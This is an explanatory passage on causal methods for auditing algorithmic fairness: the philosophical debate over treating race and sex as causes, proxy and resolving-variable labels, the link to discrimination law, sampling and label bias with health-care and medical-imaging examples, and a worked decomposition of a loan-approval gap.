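School records are a confounder if "race" means perceived race, and a mediator if it means a social position. With the same data, any part of the gap that runs through schooling is therefore spurious under the first definition and an effect of race under the second.

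Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua (2022), in *On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning*, point out that biological sex is random at birth, so a simple comparison of men and women can give its total effect. Because race depends on ancestry, the effects of inherited poverty will look spurious if the auditor treats the parents' race as an ordinary confounder. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, recommend also treating the mother's race as a protected attribute whenever it appears in the graph as a cause of the person's own race.

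### The objection that social categories have no separate effects

For some critics, no choice of meaning is enough to make race or sex a proper variable in a causal graph. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, make the case roughly as follows:

1. A causal model needs parts that can change separately. Each arrow represents its own mechanism, and changing one mechanism leaves the others as they were. This property is called *modularity*.
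2. Some features that a graph presents as effects of a social category are really part of what makes the category what it is.
3. Nobody can change such a feature and leave the category as it was.
4. "The effect of sex, all else equal" therefore has no clear meaning if "all else" includes features that make up sex.

Calculating a direct effect shows why modularity matters. To find the direct effect of sex on admission to Berkeley's mathematics department, the auditor imagines that everyone applies to mathematics, and compares the admission rates if they all report being male and if they all report being female. She assumes that "male", "female" and "mathematics" keep their meaning in a world where sex is unrelated to what people study.

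The second step relies on a distinction between causing something and constituting it. A cause comes before its effect, as when a thrown rock breaks a window. Constituents exist at the same time as the thing they make up. August is part of summer in the northern hemisphere by definition, not a cause of it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main example is Catholicism, which they take to consist partly of Sunday Mass and belief in the authority of the Pope. They accept that an individual Catholic can skip Mass. But if all Catholics went to synagogue on Saturdays instead, "Catholic" would mean something else, and we would have no reason to expect employers to react to it as they do now.

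They think the same is true of sex. More men than women apply to study mathematics, and people regard it as a male subject. They see this as part of what it means socially to be a man or a woman, so they think it is a mistake to draw it as an arrow from sex to department choice.

The supermarket example has the same problem. For observant members of the minority religion, keeping the day of rest is part of belonging to it. An auditor who compares applicants with the same weekend availability is mostly comparing the majority with minority applicants who do not keep that day. Her findings may be accurate for those applicants, but she can't assume that observant applicants would be treated the same way if they were free on Saturdays.

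Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also make a moral argument against isolating a "direct effect of sex". Suppose an admissions officer rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and unkind, but it isn't wrong in the particular way that sex discrimination is, because earlobes have no wider social significance. Sex does, partly because it is connected with careers, subjects and income. If an auditor removes all those connections to isolate the direct effect, she also removes the reason to worry about it.

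The objection does not change an audit's arithmetic. Whatever sex is, Berkeley's departments admitted men and women at similar rates overall once department choice was taken into account. The critics dispute the conclusions drawn from this, that sex had no direct effect and that the university did not discriminate. A cautious auditor can report the comparison within departments without drawing either conclusion.

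The argument also depends on whether a particular feature is a constituent of the category or an effect of it, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann offer no test for telling the two apart. Some features are clearly effects. Sex influences height, for example, and we can draw that arrow without a theory of social meaning. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann propose replacing causal graphs with diagrams of what constitutes a category, but they give no method for calculating anything from these diagrams.

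### Which features should stay the same?

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, reach a similar conclusion by reviewing theories of what race is. Some philosophers deny that races exist, in which case there is nothing to change. Others hold that history and power created racial categories, and Kasirzadeh and Smart doubt that anyone can vary race separately from that history. They reject the remaining view, that race is a biological trait, as scientifically outdated, though it would suit a causal model.

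They dismiss the historical view too quickly. Citizenship is also a social creation, and it clearly affects which jobs a person can take. Their other argument is harder to answer. To judge a statement such as "If Nora had not been Latina, the university would have admitted her," we need to know how similar the imagined Nora is to the real one. Suppose the university requires 70 points, Nora scored 67, and poorer schools lowered the scores of Latina applicants like her by 5 points. If the imagined Nora keeps her score, the university rejects her. If she also attends better schools, she scores 72 and gets in.

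The US Supreme Court divided over a choice of this kind in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), which concerned a man whose employer had fired him for being gay. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) explains that the majority compared him with a woman who is attracted to men. The employer would have kept her, so his sex made the difference. The dissenters compared him with a woman who is attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired. Both sides changed his sex and held his sexuality fixed, but the majority described his sexuality as attraction to men, while the dissenters described it as attraction to the same sex.

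Kasirzadeh and Smart would allow such comparisons once designers have answered a list of questions, including which account of race they adopted, whom they consulted about it, and why they held certain features fixed. An auditor could answer these in a page or two, and readers would then know which version of Nora the auditor had in mind.

### What the replies rescue

Kusner and colleagues call it counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. They treat a change of race as shorthand for many specific changes, each of which might be possible even if nobody could make them all at once. For example, an experimenter can change the race that an employer perceives by changing the names on job applications.

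This reply works for experiments with names and for audits of how a decision-maker reacts to perceived race, but it does not cover the effects of race on someone's earlier life. The main example in *Counterfactual Fairness* has arrows from race to university grades and law school entrance test scores, which an admissions officer's perceptions could not alter. Mossé and colleagues add that perceptions of race are tied to perceptions of names and education, so the problem of separability returns. For example, a name that suggests a particular race may change how an employer views the applicant's home town. This matters less for the experiment, however, because the changed view is one of the ways the name leads the employer to treat applicants differently.

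According to *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026), VanderWeele and Robinson proposed in 2014 to study interventions on things that policy can change, such as education and socioeconomic status. For example, an auditor might estimate how far a gap in test results would shrink if children of all races attended equally good schools. This estimate could help a government decide where to spend money, but, as Hu and Kohler-Hausmann point out, it does not show whether the people who set or mark the test are discriminating today.

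Mossé and colleagues accept that race may consist partly of social facts but argue that it can still be a cause. They give the example of a bird that has learned to peck at red objects. It pecks at a crimson object because the object is crimson, and also because it is red. Nobody can change an object from red to blue without changing its shade, but red is still a cause of the pecking. The two explanations belong in separate models, one more detailed than the other. Likewise, one model could contain race, and another the names, ancestry, schooling and social standing that make it up.

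If race consists of these features, changing race means changing some of them. This approach works well if changing different features has similar effects. For example, an experimenter can alter the likely race of a résumé's applicant by changing "Greg" to "Jamal", or "Harvard" to "Howard", a historically Black university. But employers may react more strongly to one change than to the other, in which case race has no single effect that the auditor can measure. She can still claim that race itself can lead to worse treatment, provided that she specifies which features she counts as part of race and which of them she changed.

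An auditor can also keep a person's race fixed and ask what else would have had to be different for them to get another result. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich, 2024) does this with *backtracking counterfactuals*, which vary the unmeasured background conditions and leave every equation in the model unchanged.

In one example, an employer hires every majority applicant but only the qualified minority applicants. Qualification scores in both groups follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and applicants are qualified if they score above 0. A minority applicant who scores −0.5 would have to raise her score to get the job that a majority applicant with the same score already has. The people hired have an average score of about 0.8 in the minority group and 0 in the majority group. The auditor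 can report this inequality without imagining a change in anyone's race.

Backtracking lets auditors compare opportunity and effort despite the objection about separability, but it can't be used to measure how much of a gap race caused. Auditors must also still make the moral judgement themselves. Bynum and colleagues simulated a job market in which circumstances related to age had affected one of two qualifications. When they counted that qualification as part of a person's opportunities, no model met their standard of equal opportunity, and even random hiring would have failed. When they accepted the imbalance and stopped counting it, a model could easily pass by ignoring that qualification and the age-related circumstances.

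### Labelling the paths

Once the auditor has settled what the attribute means, she can judge the paths that leave it. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, introduced two labels for this:

- A *resolving variable* is one that the protected attribute influences in a way that the auditor accepts as non-discriminatory. Department choice has this role in the usual defence of Berkeley.
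- A *proxy* is a variable that the attribute influences and that, in the auditor's view, should not affect the decision. Typical examples are a person's name and the language she speaks at home.

Some variables will be labelled neither as resolving variables nor as proxies, so the auditor also needs a default. Under what Kilbertus and colleagues call the sceptical viewpoint, every path from the attribute to the decision is a problem unless it passes through a resolving variable. A decision with a problematic path exhibits *unresolved discrimination*. Under the benevolent viewpoint, every path is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy.

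The result of an audit can depend on how the auditor treats unlabelled variables by default. Suppose that religion affects how long a supermarket's job applicants have been in work, and that the auditor has not labelled time in work. A sceptical auditor objects to this variable's influence until the supermarket justifies it, while a benevolent one accepts it until someone shows that the variable is a proxy for religion.

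The sceptical viewpoint has two familiar special cases. If no variable is resolving, the attribute must not influence the decision at all. This is a causal counterpart of demographic parity, although the groups' decision rates can still differ because of confounders. If the true outcome is the only resolving variable, the result is a causal counterpart of equalized odds.

The proxy and resolving labels can also conflict. Suppose religion affects where a family lives, the neighbourhood affects a child's school grades, and an employer hires by grades. If address is a proxy and grades are a resolving variable, the path is acceptable from the sceptical viewpoint and unacceptable from the benevolent one. Binkyte and colleagues resolve such conflicts by accepting a path if at least one mediator on it is acceptable. Under that rule, the effects of housing segregation on hiring would be acceptable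 if they passed through grades. An auditor should therefore check how the attribute influences a variable before accepting that variable as resolving. Kilbertus and colleagues concede that a full treatment would judge every path separately, but consider this tedious in practice.

The right label also depends on the decision. In an example from Binkyte and colleagues, an employer could justify preferring candidates with a record of community service, but not candidates from certain addresses. A volunteer fire brigade, however, may have good reason to prefer people who live near the station. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) describes labelling as a deliberate judgement that depends on the context.

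Even with labels chosen, different models can fit the same data. Kilbertus and colleagues construct two such models whose best predictors give every person the same score. One predictor relies only on a resolving variable and is free of unresolved discrimination, while the other uses the attribute directly and exhibits unresolved discrimination.

The labels are therefore only as reliable as the graph, and Zanna and colleagues warn that claims about legitimate mediators depend on a valid causal model. *Implementing Causal Perception* (2026) compares two observers with different causal models, only one of which has a direct arrow from gender to the decision. The calculated effect of gender is much smaller in the model without the arrow. Someone who thinks gender should not directly influence the decision may prefer that model, but whether the arrow belongs in the graph depends on whether gender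 does directly influence the decision.

Labelling a variable as a proxy does not remove its influence, and neither does deleting it. Other columns may still carry that influence, as the first professor's marks did in the earlier example of the two courses.

### How the paths relate to discrimination law

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. *Disparate impact* means using an apparently neutral practice that disadvantages one group. An employer can defend such a practice as a *business necessity* if it is relevant to the job. Plečko and Bareinboim match disparate treatment to the direct path and disparate impact to the indirect and spurious paths. Accepting business necessity as a defence resembles labelling a mediator as resolving.

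European Union law makes a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. *Direct discrimination* is treating someone less favourably because of a protected attribute. *Indirect discrimination* occurs when a neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

| Path | United States | European Union | Possible justification |
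|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute → decision | disparate treatment | direct discrimination | only in narrow cases, such as casting an actor |
| Attribute → mediator → decision | disparate impact | indirect discrimination | business necessity, or a legitimate aim and proportionate means |
| Attribute ← confounder → decision | disparate impact | indirect discrimination | the same |

The table is a useful starting point, but the match is inexact. An employer who picks applicants by address in order to exclude a racial group commits disparate treatment, even though race influences the decision through a mediator. Pregnancy is another exception. A graph would show it as a mediator between sex and hiring, but in the *Dekker* case of 1990 the European Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination. The court treated pregnancy as inseparable from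 sex, much as Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would recommend.

A direct effect of zero does not always mean that an employer has obeyed the law either. The usual legal test is whether the outcome would have been different *but for* the person's sex or race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann point out that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main American employment statute, also prohibits decisions motivated partly by sex or race. A manager who counts an applicant's sex against her may therefore break the law even if he would have rejected her anyway for lack of experience.

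Another difference is that a court deciding a disparate impact claim asks whether the employer's practice caused the disparity, while a fairness graph shows whether the attribute caused the outcome. Suppose the supermarket chain hires only in regions where few members of the minority live. Region is a confounder, so this part of the gap is spurious and not an effect of religion. But the practice still caused a disparity, and the chain may have to justify the practice.

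Even when an employer has a good justification, an American plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative that would serve its needs with less harm to the group. The supermarket might lose despite its need for weekend workers if swapping shifts would keep its shops staffed. A resolving label marks a variable as relevant but does not show whether there was a better way to use it.

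*The Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) notes that the four-fifths rule belongs to disparate impact law. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. The order did not repeal the doctrine, which Congress wrote into Title VII in 1991, and people can still sue under it.

### Prior arrests, judged both ways

Reasonable people disagree about whether prior arrests are a fair mediator. Suppose a court uses software to predict who will reoffend. The software labels 60% of people with a prior arrest as high-risk, and 10% of people without one. In group A, 100 of 1,000 people have a prior arrest, and in group B, 200 of 1,000 do. The software therefore labels 15% of group A and 20% of group B as high-risk. Prior arrests account for the whole gap of 5 percentage points.

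At least two explanations fit these figures:

| Explanation | Offenders in group A | Share arrested | Offenders in group B | Share arrested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group B offends more | 200 | 50% | 400 | 50% |
| Police watch group B more closely | 400 | 25% | 400 | 50% |

If group B offends more, there is a case for treating prior arrests as a resolving variable. The police catch the same share of offenders in both groups, so the records are an equally good guide to past conduct in each. A court has reason to consider what a person has done, and ignoring it could put future victims at risk.

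An auditor might still refuse to call this influence fair. If members of group B offend more because discrimination has kept them poor, the software passes on the effects of that discrimination. Someone defending the software could reply that a court should judge the risk a defendant poses and leave poverty to other institutions. They disagree about what courts are responsible for, and more facts about the police won't settle that.

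If the police watch group B more closely, using arrests is much harder to defend. Kusner and colleagues explain that this can happen when segregated housing concentrates racial groups in different neighbourhoods, because the police make more arrests where they have more officers. In the example, equal numbers of people in each group have offended, but offenders in group B are twice as likely to have a record. The software therefore gives different labels to people who behaved the same way, which is a strong reason to treat prior arrests as a proxy.

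Whether an influence is fair also depends on the purpose of the decision. In 2012 guidance, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission said that an arrest alone does not justify refusing someone a job, because it does not establish that the person committed a crime. The conduct behind the arrest may justify refusal if it makes the person unsuitable for the position. An auditor could therefore accept that past conduct influences hiring but still object to using arrests to measure it.

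The best solution is often to divide the variable. In a more detailed graph, offending and police presence each have an arrow to arrests, and the auditor can label offending as resolving and police presence as a proxy. Suppose the police arrested a third of the 300 people in group A who had offended and half of the 400 in group B. If they had arrested a third in both groups, about 133 people in group B would have a record instead of 200, and the gap in high-risk labels would be about 1.7 points instead of 5. An auditor who accepts the influence of offending would object only to the other 3.3 points or so.

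To divide the variable like this, she needs information from outside the court's records, such as surveys of victims or data on police patrols. Without it, she can report the audit's conclusion under each explanation. She should also check how the court measured reoffending, because if it counted new arrests, the same policing has also affected the outcome.

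## Finding bias from sampling, measurement and labels

An auditor can judge every path in the causal graph correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion if the records misrepresent what happened. The records may leave out some of the people (*selection bias*), contain a stand-in for the outcome that matters (*label bias*), or describe one group less accurately than another (*measurement bias*). In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) examined the benchmark datasets that researchers use to test fairness methods and found selection bias in 85% of them and label bias in 69%. The auditor can represent each fault by adding nodes to the graph, and then work out what she needs to learn from outside the data.

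### People missing from the data

The auditor represents selection by adding a node for "is in the data", with an arrow from each variable that affects whether a person has a record. Everyone in the data has the same value of this node, so any analysis of the data conditions on it. If two variables both affect the node, it is a collider, and conditioning on it can create a false link between them, as in the supermarket's payroll records.

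Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply to a company, and each group has 200 applicants at each skill level from 1 to 5. The company hires people from group A if their skill is at least 3, but people from group B only if it is at least 4. It keeps records only of its employees, so the causal graph is group → hired ← skill, with another arrow from hired to "is in the data".

| | Group A | Group B |
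|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Average skill of applicants | 3 | 3 |
| Employees | 600 | 400 |
| Average skill of employees | 4 | 4.5 |

A model trained on the employee records learns that people from group B are half a point more skilled, although the two groups of applicants were equally skilled. Group predicts skill among employees because applicants from group B had to meet a higher standard to be hired. This false link favours the group that the company treated worse, so an auditor who saw only these records might not suspect discrimination against group B.

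Selection can also make a fair employer look unfair. In an example from *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination*, the data come mostly from labour union records, and people are more likely to appear in them if they are liberal or if they got the job. Suppose the employer hires 300 of 1,000 liberal applicants and 300 of 1,000 conservative applicants, all of whom join the union. Of the rejected applicants, 300 liberals and 100 conservatives appear in the records because of their activism. In the records, the employer then appears to have hired 50% of the liberals and 75% of the conservatives.

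These numbers produce a large error, but *Collider stratification bias II*, an epidemiology article on the size of such errors, explains that they are often small, although they can sometimes reverse an effect. An auditor who finds a collider in her graph therefore still has to estimate the size of the error.

The employee records show nobody in group B with a skill of 3, which may mean that the company set a different hiring bar for that group. But a fair company would have the same records if nobody with that skill had applied from group B. The auditor needs information about rejected applicants to tell the two explanations apart.

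Applicant records may also let her repair the data by reweighting. If the company had hired half of the group B applicants with a skill of 3, its records would contain 100 of them, and the average skill of group B employees would be 4.2. Counting each of those 100 people twice would bring the average down to 4, the same as for group A. With the strict bar, the company hired none of these applicants, so it would need new data, for example from skill tests that it gives to all applicants.

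### What past decisions leave recoverable

Lending records show repayment only for applicants who were granted loans, and court records show reoffending only for defendants who were released. *The Importance of Modeling Data Missingness in Algorithmic Fairness* (Goel, Amayuelas and colleagues, 2020) uses causal graphs to work out what an analyst can still learn from such records.

If an algorithm approved loans using only recorded features, then approval is unrelated to repayment among applicants with the same features. The repayment rate among borrowers is therefore a reliable estimate for all applicants with those features, as long as enough of them got loans. But the analyst can't work out from approved loans alone, however many she studies, how common the features are among all applicants. She needs this to calculate a new model's approval rate in each group, so she has to get it from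 application records or another outside source.

Selection causes more trouble when it depends on human decisions. A judge may release a defendant partly because his family came to court. If family support also makes him less likely to reoffend, and nobody recorded it, the released defendants differ from detained ones who look the same on paper. The reoffending rate among released defendants then underestimates how often the detained ones would have reoffended if released. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) give a general rule: the best possible model for the selected people also works for everyone if its features block every path between selection and the outcome.

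Fairness constraints don't remove selection bias, because a model can satisfy them only among the people selected into the training data. Goel and colleagues used a method that aims for demographic parity to train a model on incomplete COMPAS data. The parity gap was about 2 percentage points in the training data and 27 points, in the opposite direction, in the test data.

*Consistent Range Approximation for Fair Predictive Modeling* (Zhu, Sabri and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example in which a model's error rates are equal in the sampled data but not in the whole population. The police have records of six people out of nine, and the model predicts who is high-risk. It is right about all six, so its error rates among them are equal for Black and white people. It is wrong about the other three. Among all nine, it identifies all three high-risk Black people but only one of the two high-risk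 white people.

Zhu and colleagues suggest combining a graph of the data collection with outside statistics, such as census figures on who lives in each zip code. If these don't determine the gap exactly, they can still give a range for it, as a later section explains. Zhu and colleagues also prove that selection does not always make a model unfair; whether it does depends on which variables have arrows into the selection node.

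The auditor also has to decide whom the data should represent. Even a list of all applicants can leave out people affected by discrimination because, as Fawkes and colleagues point out, women may have learned not to apply to a firm with a history of rejecting them. The firm could then treat its few female applicants fairly and still have a mostly male workforce because of past discrimination. To detect this, the auditor would need data on everyone qualified for such jobs.

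### Health costs as a stand-in for illness

Label bias arises when a model learns to predict something other than what its users want to know. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied the best-known case, an American algorithm that selected patients for extra care. Hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest medical needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. Hospitals automatically considered patients for the extra care if their predicted cost was in the top 3%.

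The graph has two routes from race to cost:

- race → illness → cost
- race → access to care → cost

"Access" here covers everything that affects how much care a sick person receives, including transport, time off work, trust in doctors and how doctors treat the patient. A hospital looking for sick patients has good reason to use differences in cost that come from illness, but differences that come from access make patients who struggle to get care look healthier than they are. The algorithm did not use race as an input, but the bias remained because the cost figures it learned from already reflected unequal access.

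Care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. At the score where automatic selection began, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

A statistical audit could easily have missed this bias. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, so the algorithm was well calibrated for cost, the outcome in its training data. Obermeyer and colleagues found it because they also had diagnoses and laboratory results, such as blood sugar levels.

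"Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" simulated a fairer selection to estimate how many Black patients the algorithm had missed. The simulation replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until patients on either side were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used each patient's actual health, which a real algorithm has to predict, so these figures don't measure the effect of a better label, though people often quote them that way.

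Obermeyer and colleagues also trained three new models on different labels. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| What the model predicted | Black patients among those selected | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
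| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The patients selected with the new label also accounted for more of the illness that the programme was meant to treat, though less of the spending.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A label that combined health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

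The new labels may still contain some of the old bias. A condition appears in the records only if a doctor diagnoses it, so unequal access to care probably hides some illness. Ideally, the hospital would examine a random sample of patients and compare the results with their records. Even if the sample were too small to train a model, the hospital could use it to check which label was closest to actual need.

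When nobody can measure the true outcome, developers may be able to specify what they are looking for instead. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) proposes basing predictions on expert-defined criteria, so that a model relies less on past decision-makers' preferences. These criteria also need auditing, since they too may favour one group.

An accurate label can also mislead if the organisation influenced the outcome it records. In an example from Fawkes and colleagues, a bank predicts who will repay a loan but also sets the interest rates. If it charges one group higher rates, more of that group will default, and the records will make the group look riskier. Relabelling can't fix this because the defaults really happened. The auditor needs the interest rates to add the path group → interest rate → default to her graph.

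### Features that mean different things in different groups

*ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) gives the example of using "days worked in the past three years" to measure job stability. Maternity leave reduces the number of days worked but does not make a woman's job less stable. In the graph, job stability and maternity leave both have arrows to days worked, but only job stability influences the outcome.

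Suppose a full-time employee works 660 days in three years. A woman who took six months of leave has worked 550, the same as a man who was unemployed for six months. A lender's model that uses days worked but not sex will treat the two alike and underestimate her. A model that also uses sex can correct only for the average effect of leave. If a quarter of the women took six months off, it will add about 28 days for every woman, which is too few for those who took leave and too many for the rest. The lender would do better to record the leave and add the missed days back.

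Repayment rates may contain a hint of this fault. If women with 550 days repay as often as men with 660, the feature probably measures something different for women. But women might repay more often for some other reason, so the auditor should also check leave records, at least for a sample.

Arrest records are harder to correct because the police influence both the feature and the label. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, show that giving a model more information can then make it worse. Imagine two neighbourhoods of 1,000 people, in each of which 500 have committed an offence. The police arrested half of the offenders in the first neighbourhood and a quarter in the second. In the next year, 60% of past offenders and 20% of everyone else will offend, and the police will arrest the same shares as before. Consider the people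 who have no arrest record:

| | Heavily policed | Lightly policed |
|---|---|---|
| People without an arrest record | 750 | 875 |
| Of these, past offenders | 250 | 375 |
| Will offend next year | 33% | 37% |
| Police will arrest next year | 17% | 9% |

A clean record is better evidence of innocence where the police make more arrests, so people with clean records in a heavily policed neighbourhood are less likely to offend than people with clean records elsewhere. But they are still more likely to be arrested, so a model that uses neighbourhood to predict arrests will rate them as riskier. Without the neighbourhood column, the model would at least rate the two groups equally.

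Zanger-Tishler and colleagues derive a rule from cases like this. Leaving out a feature improves predictions of the true outcome if the feature enters the model linearly and, among people who are alike in their other features, is linked to the recorded outcome in one direction and to the true outcome in the other. The auditor can calculate the link to the recorded outcome from the data, but for the link to the true outcome she needs outside evidence, such as surveys about offending, or an assumption. If people in the heavily policed neighbourhood really did offend much more, the model should keep the column.

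They also tried leaving out features in a synthetic version of the health-care data. One model predicted costs from 150 features, and another from only the 128 that described current health, without past costs or demographic details. The smaller model found more patients with high needs and selected more Black patients, whatever the size of the programme. A hospital that has only cost labels could therefore reduce the bias by choosing its features more carefully.

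### Medical images

The same approach works for images, although their features are harder to name. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) starts with a graph in which a disease causes visible signs in a scan and also determines the recorded diagnosis. The patient's group influences other parts of the image, such as skin colour or marks left by a particular scanner. If there are no other arrows, those parts don't help a model predict the diagnosis once it has the signs of disease. Any of three extra arrows from the group can make them useful, and each arrow can be acceptable or unfair.

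| Difference between groups | Extra arrow | Acceptable example | Unfair example | Remedy if unfair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | group → disease | Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people | unequal access to skin clinics distorts how common a disease appears in each racial group | collect more data or rebalance it |
| Presentation | group → visible signs | breast cancer looks different in men and women because their tissue differs in density | regions refer patients for ultrasound at different stages of a disease | collect better data |
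| Annotation | group → recorded diagnosis | doctors consider age when they diagnose osteoporosis | a language model extracts diagnoses less accurately from reports in some languages | relabel all images consistently |

The unfair example of prevalence is a case of selection bias, because patients who can't get to a clinic never enter the data.

Jones and colleagues stress that an auditor can't tell the acceptable example in each row from the unfair one using the data alone. They suggest asking whether the difference would remain in an unbiased clinic. The link between age and Alzheimer's would remain, so a model should use it. A difference in referral policy might not, and a model that relied on it could fail elsewhere. To answer this, an auditor has to know how hospitals chose, scanned and diagnosed their patients.

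Wrong labels do more damage when a model can tell which group a patient belongs to. In *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, Jones and Glocker (2025) tested eleven pairings of an image dataset with an attribute such as age, sex or race. They first measured how well a classifier could recognise the group, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score for sex was 0.64 in one set of eye photographs and 0.99 in one set of chest X-rays. They then changed the labels of 25% of the sick patients in one group to "healthy", trained models on these data, and tested them against the correct labels.

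Accuracy did not fall significantly where the group score was below 0.9. Above that, it tended to fall further for the mislabelled group as the group became easier to recognise. A model that can recognise the group can learn a separate rule for it, including the label errors; otherwise it has to learn one rule for everyone, and the correct labels outweigh the wrong ones. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) describes a similar pattern for proxies, with label bias doing more harm in datasets whose other features strongly revealed the protected attribute.

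Jones and Glocker prove that removing all information about the group from what the model learns can't improve predictions if the test data have the same biases as the training data. If removing the information makes any difference, the information was helping to predict the recorded labels, and it would help on the test data too. Removing it can help only where the model will face different conditions, or where the true diagnoses differ from the recorded ones. A developer who tests the model on images with the same faulty labels will see the accuracy fall and may wrongly abandon the repair.

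Clean test labels are valuable even if relabelling the whole dataset is too expensive. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) simulated label errors in one subgroup of breast scans. The model's performance in the subgroups differed notably depending on whether the researchers used correct labels to choose its cut-off score. A hospital with a limited budget could start by checking the labels on the images it uses to choose the cut-off.

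Labels can also be wrong in degree. Some models learn to outline tumours or organs from hand-drawn outlines. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) cites evidence that these outlines can be systematically too large or too small for certain skin tones or tissue densities. A count of correct diagnoses would not reveal this, so the auditor needs experts to redraw a sample of outlines from each group, following the same instructions.

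Several faults can occur in the same dataset. *CIPHER* (2026) draws four routes by which a patient's group can bias chest X-ray data. One runs through the disease to selection, so images of a particular disease in a particular group may be missing even if the group as a whole is well represented. *CIPHER* argues that generating more artificial images is not enough, because each route needs its own remedy. For example, extra images could fill a gap left by selection, but images generated from wrongly labelled scans would probably repeat the errors.

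## Measuring how much of a gap each path carries

Once the auditor has sorted the variables and checked the records, she can calculate how much of a gap is direct, indirect and spurious. For the simplified Berkeley model, a single equation was enough, gap = *a* + *l* × *b*, because the model had no confounders and men had the same advantage in every department. The general method works without these simplifications. The auditor starts with one group's figures, replaces them one set at a time with the other group's, and records how much the outcome changes at each step.

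### A loan example

Suppose 1,000 people from an ethnic minority and 1,000 people from the majority apply to a bank for loans. The bank records each applicant's age and whether he or she has a permanent job. Age is a confounder, because ethnicity does not influence it but the majority applicants are older on average. A permanent job is a mediator, because employers may prefer the majority. The records show the following:

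- 40% of the minority applicants are over 40, compared with 60% of the majority.
- A younger minority applicant has a 30% chance of having a permanent job. Being over 40 adds 10 percentage points, and belonging to the majority adds 20.
- A younger minority applicant without a permanent job has a 20% chance of approval. Being over 40 adds 10 points, a permanent job adds 40, and belonging to the majority adds 5.

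The bank therefore approves 37.6% of the minority applicants and 53.4% of the majority, a gap of 15.8 points. The auditor starts from the minority's figures and replaces them step by step:

| Chances of approval | Job rates at each age | Ages | Approval rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| minority | minority | minority | 37.6% | |
| majority | minority | minority | 42.6% | 5.0 (direct) |
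| majority | majority | minority | 50.6% | 8.0 (indirect) |
| majority | majority | majority | 53.4% | 2.8 (spurious) |

In the second row, the bank treats minority applicants like majority applicants of the same age and job status, so they all gain 5 points. In the third row, minority applicants also have permanent jobs as often as majority applicants of their age. A permanent job adds 40 points, and 20 more people in every 100 now have one, so the rate rises by 8 points.

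In the last row, the minority also has the majority's ages. Another 20 people in every 100 are now over 40, and each gains 14 points, 10 from age itself and 4 because older people are more likely to have a permanent job. This accounts for the remaining 2.8 points.

### The three formulas

Let *x*₀ stand for the minority, *x*₁ for the majority, *z* for age, *w* for job status and *y* for approval. P(*y* | *x*₁, *z*, *w*) is the bank's approval rate for majority applicants with a given age and job status. The sign Σ means the auditor calculates the expression for every combination of *z* and *w* (or every *z*, in the spurious part) and adds the results.

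direct = Σ [P(*y* | *x*₁, *z*, *w*) − P(*y* | *x*₀, *z*, *w*)] × P(*w* | *x*₀, *z*) × P(*z* | *x*₀)

indirect = Σ P(*y* | *x*₁, *z*, *w*) × [P(*w* | *x*₁, *z*) − P(*w* | *x*₀, *z*)] × P(*z* | *x*₀)

spurious = Σ P(*y* | *x*₁, *z*) × [P(*z* | *x*₁) − P(*z* | *x*₀)]

The direct part compares approval rates between minority and majority applicants of the same age and job status, weighting each combination by its share of minority applicants. The indirect part compares how often minority and majority applicants of the same age have a permanent job, using the majority's approval rates and the minority's ages. The spurious part compares the ages of the two groups, using the majority's approval rate at each age.

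Multiplying out the brackets shows why the three parts add up. The direct part is the second row of the table minus the first, the indirect part is the third row minus the second, and the spurious part is the fourth row minus the third. In the sum, the second and third rows cancel, leaving P(*y* | *x*₁) − P(*y* | *x*₀), which is the gap.

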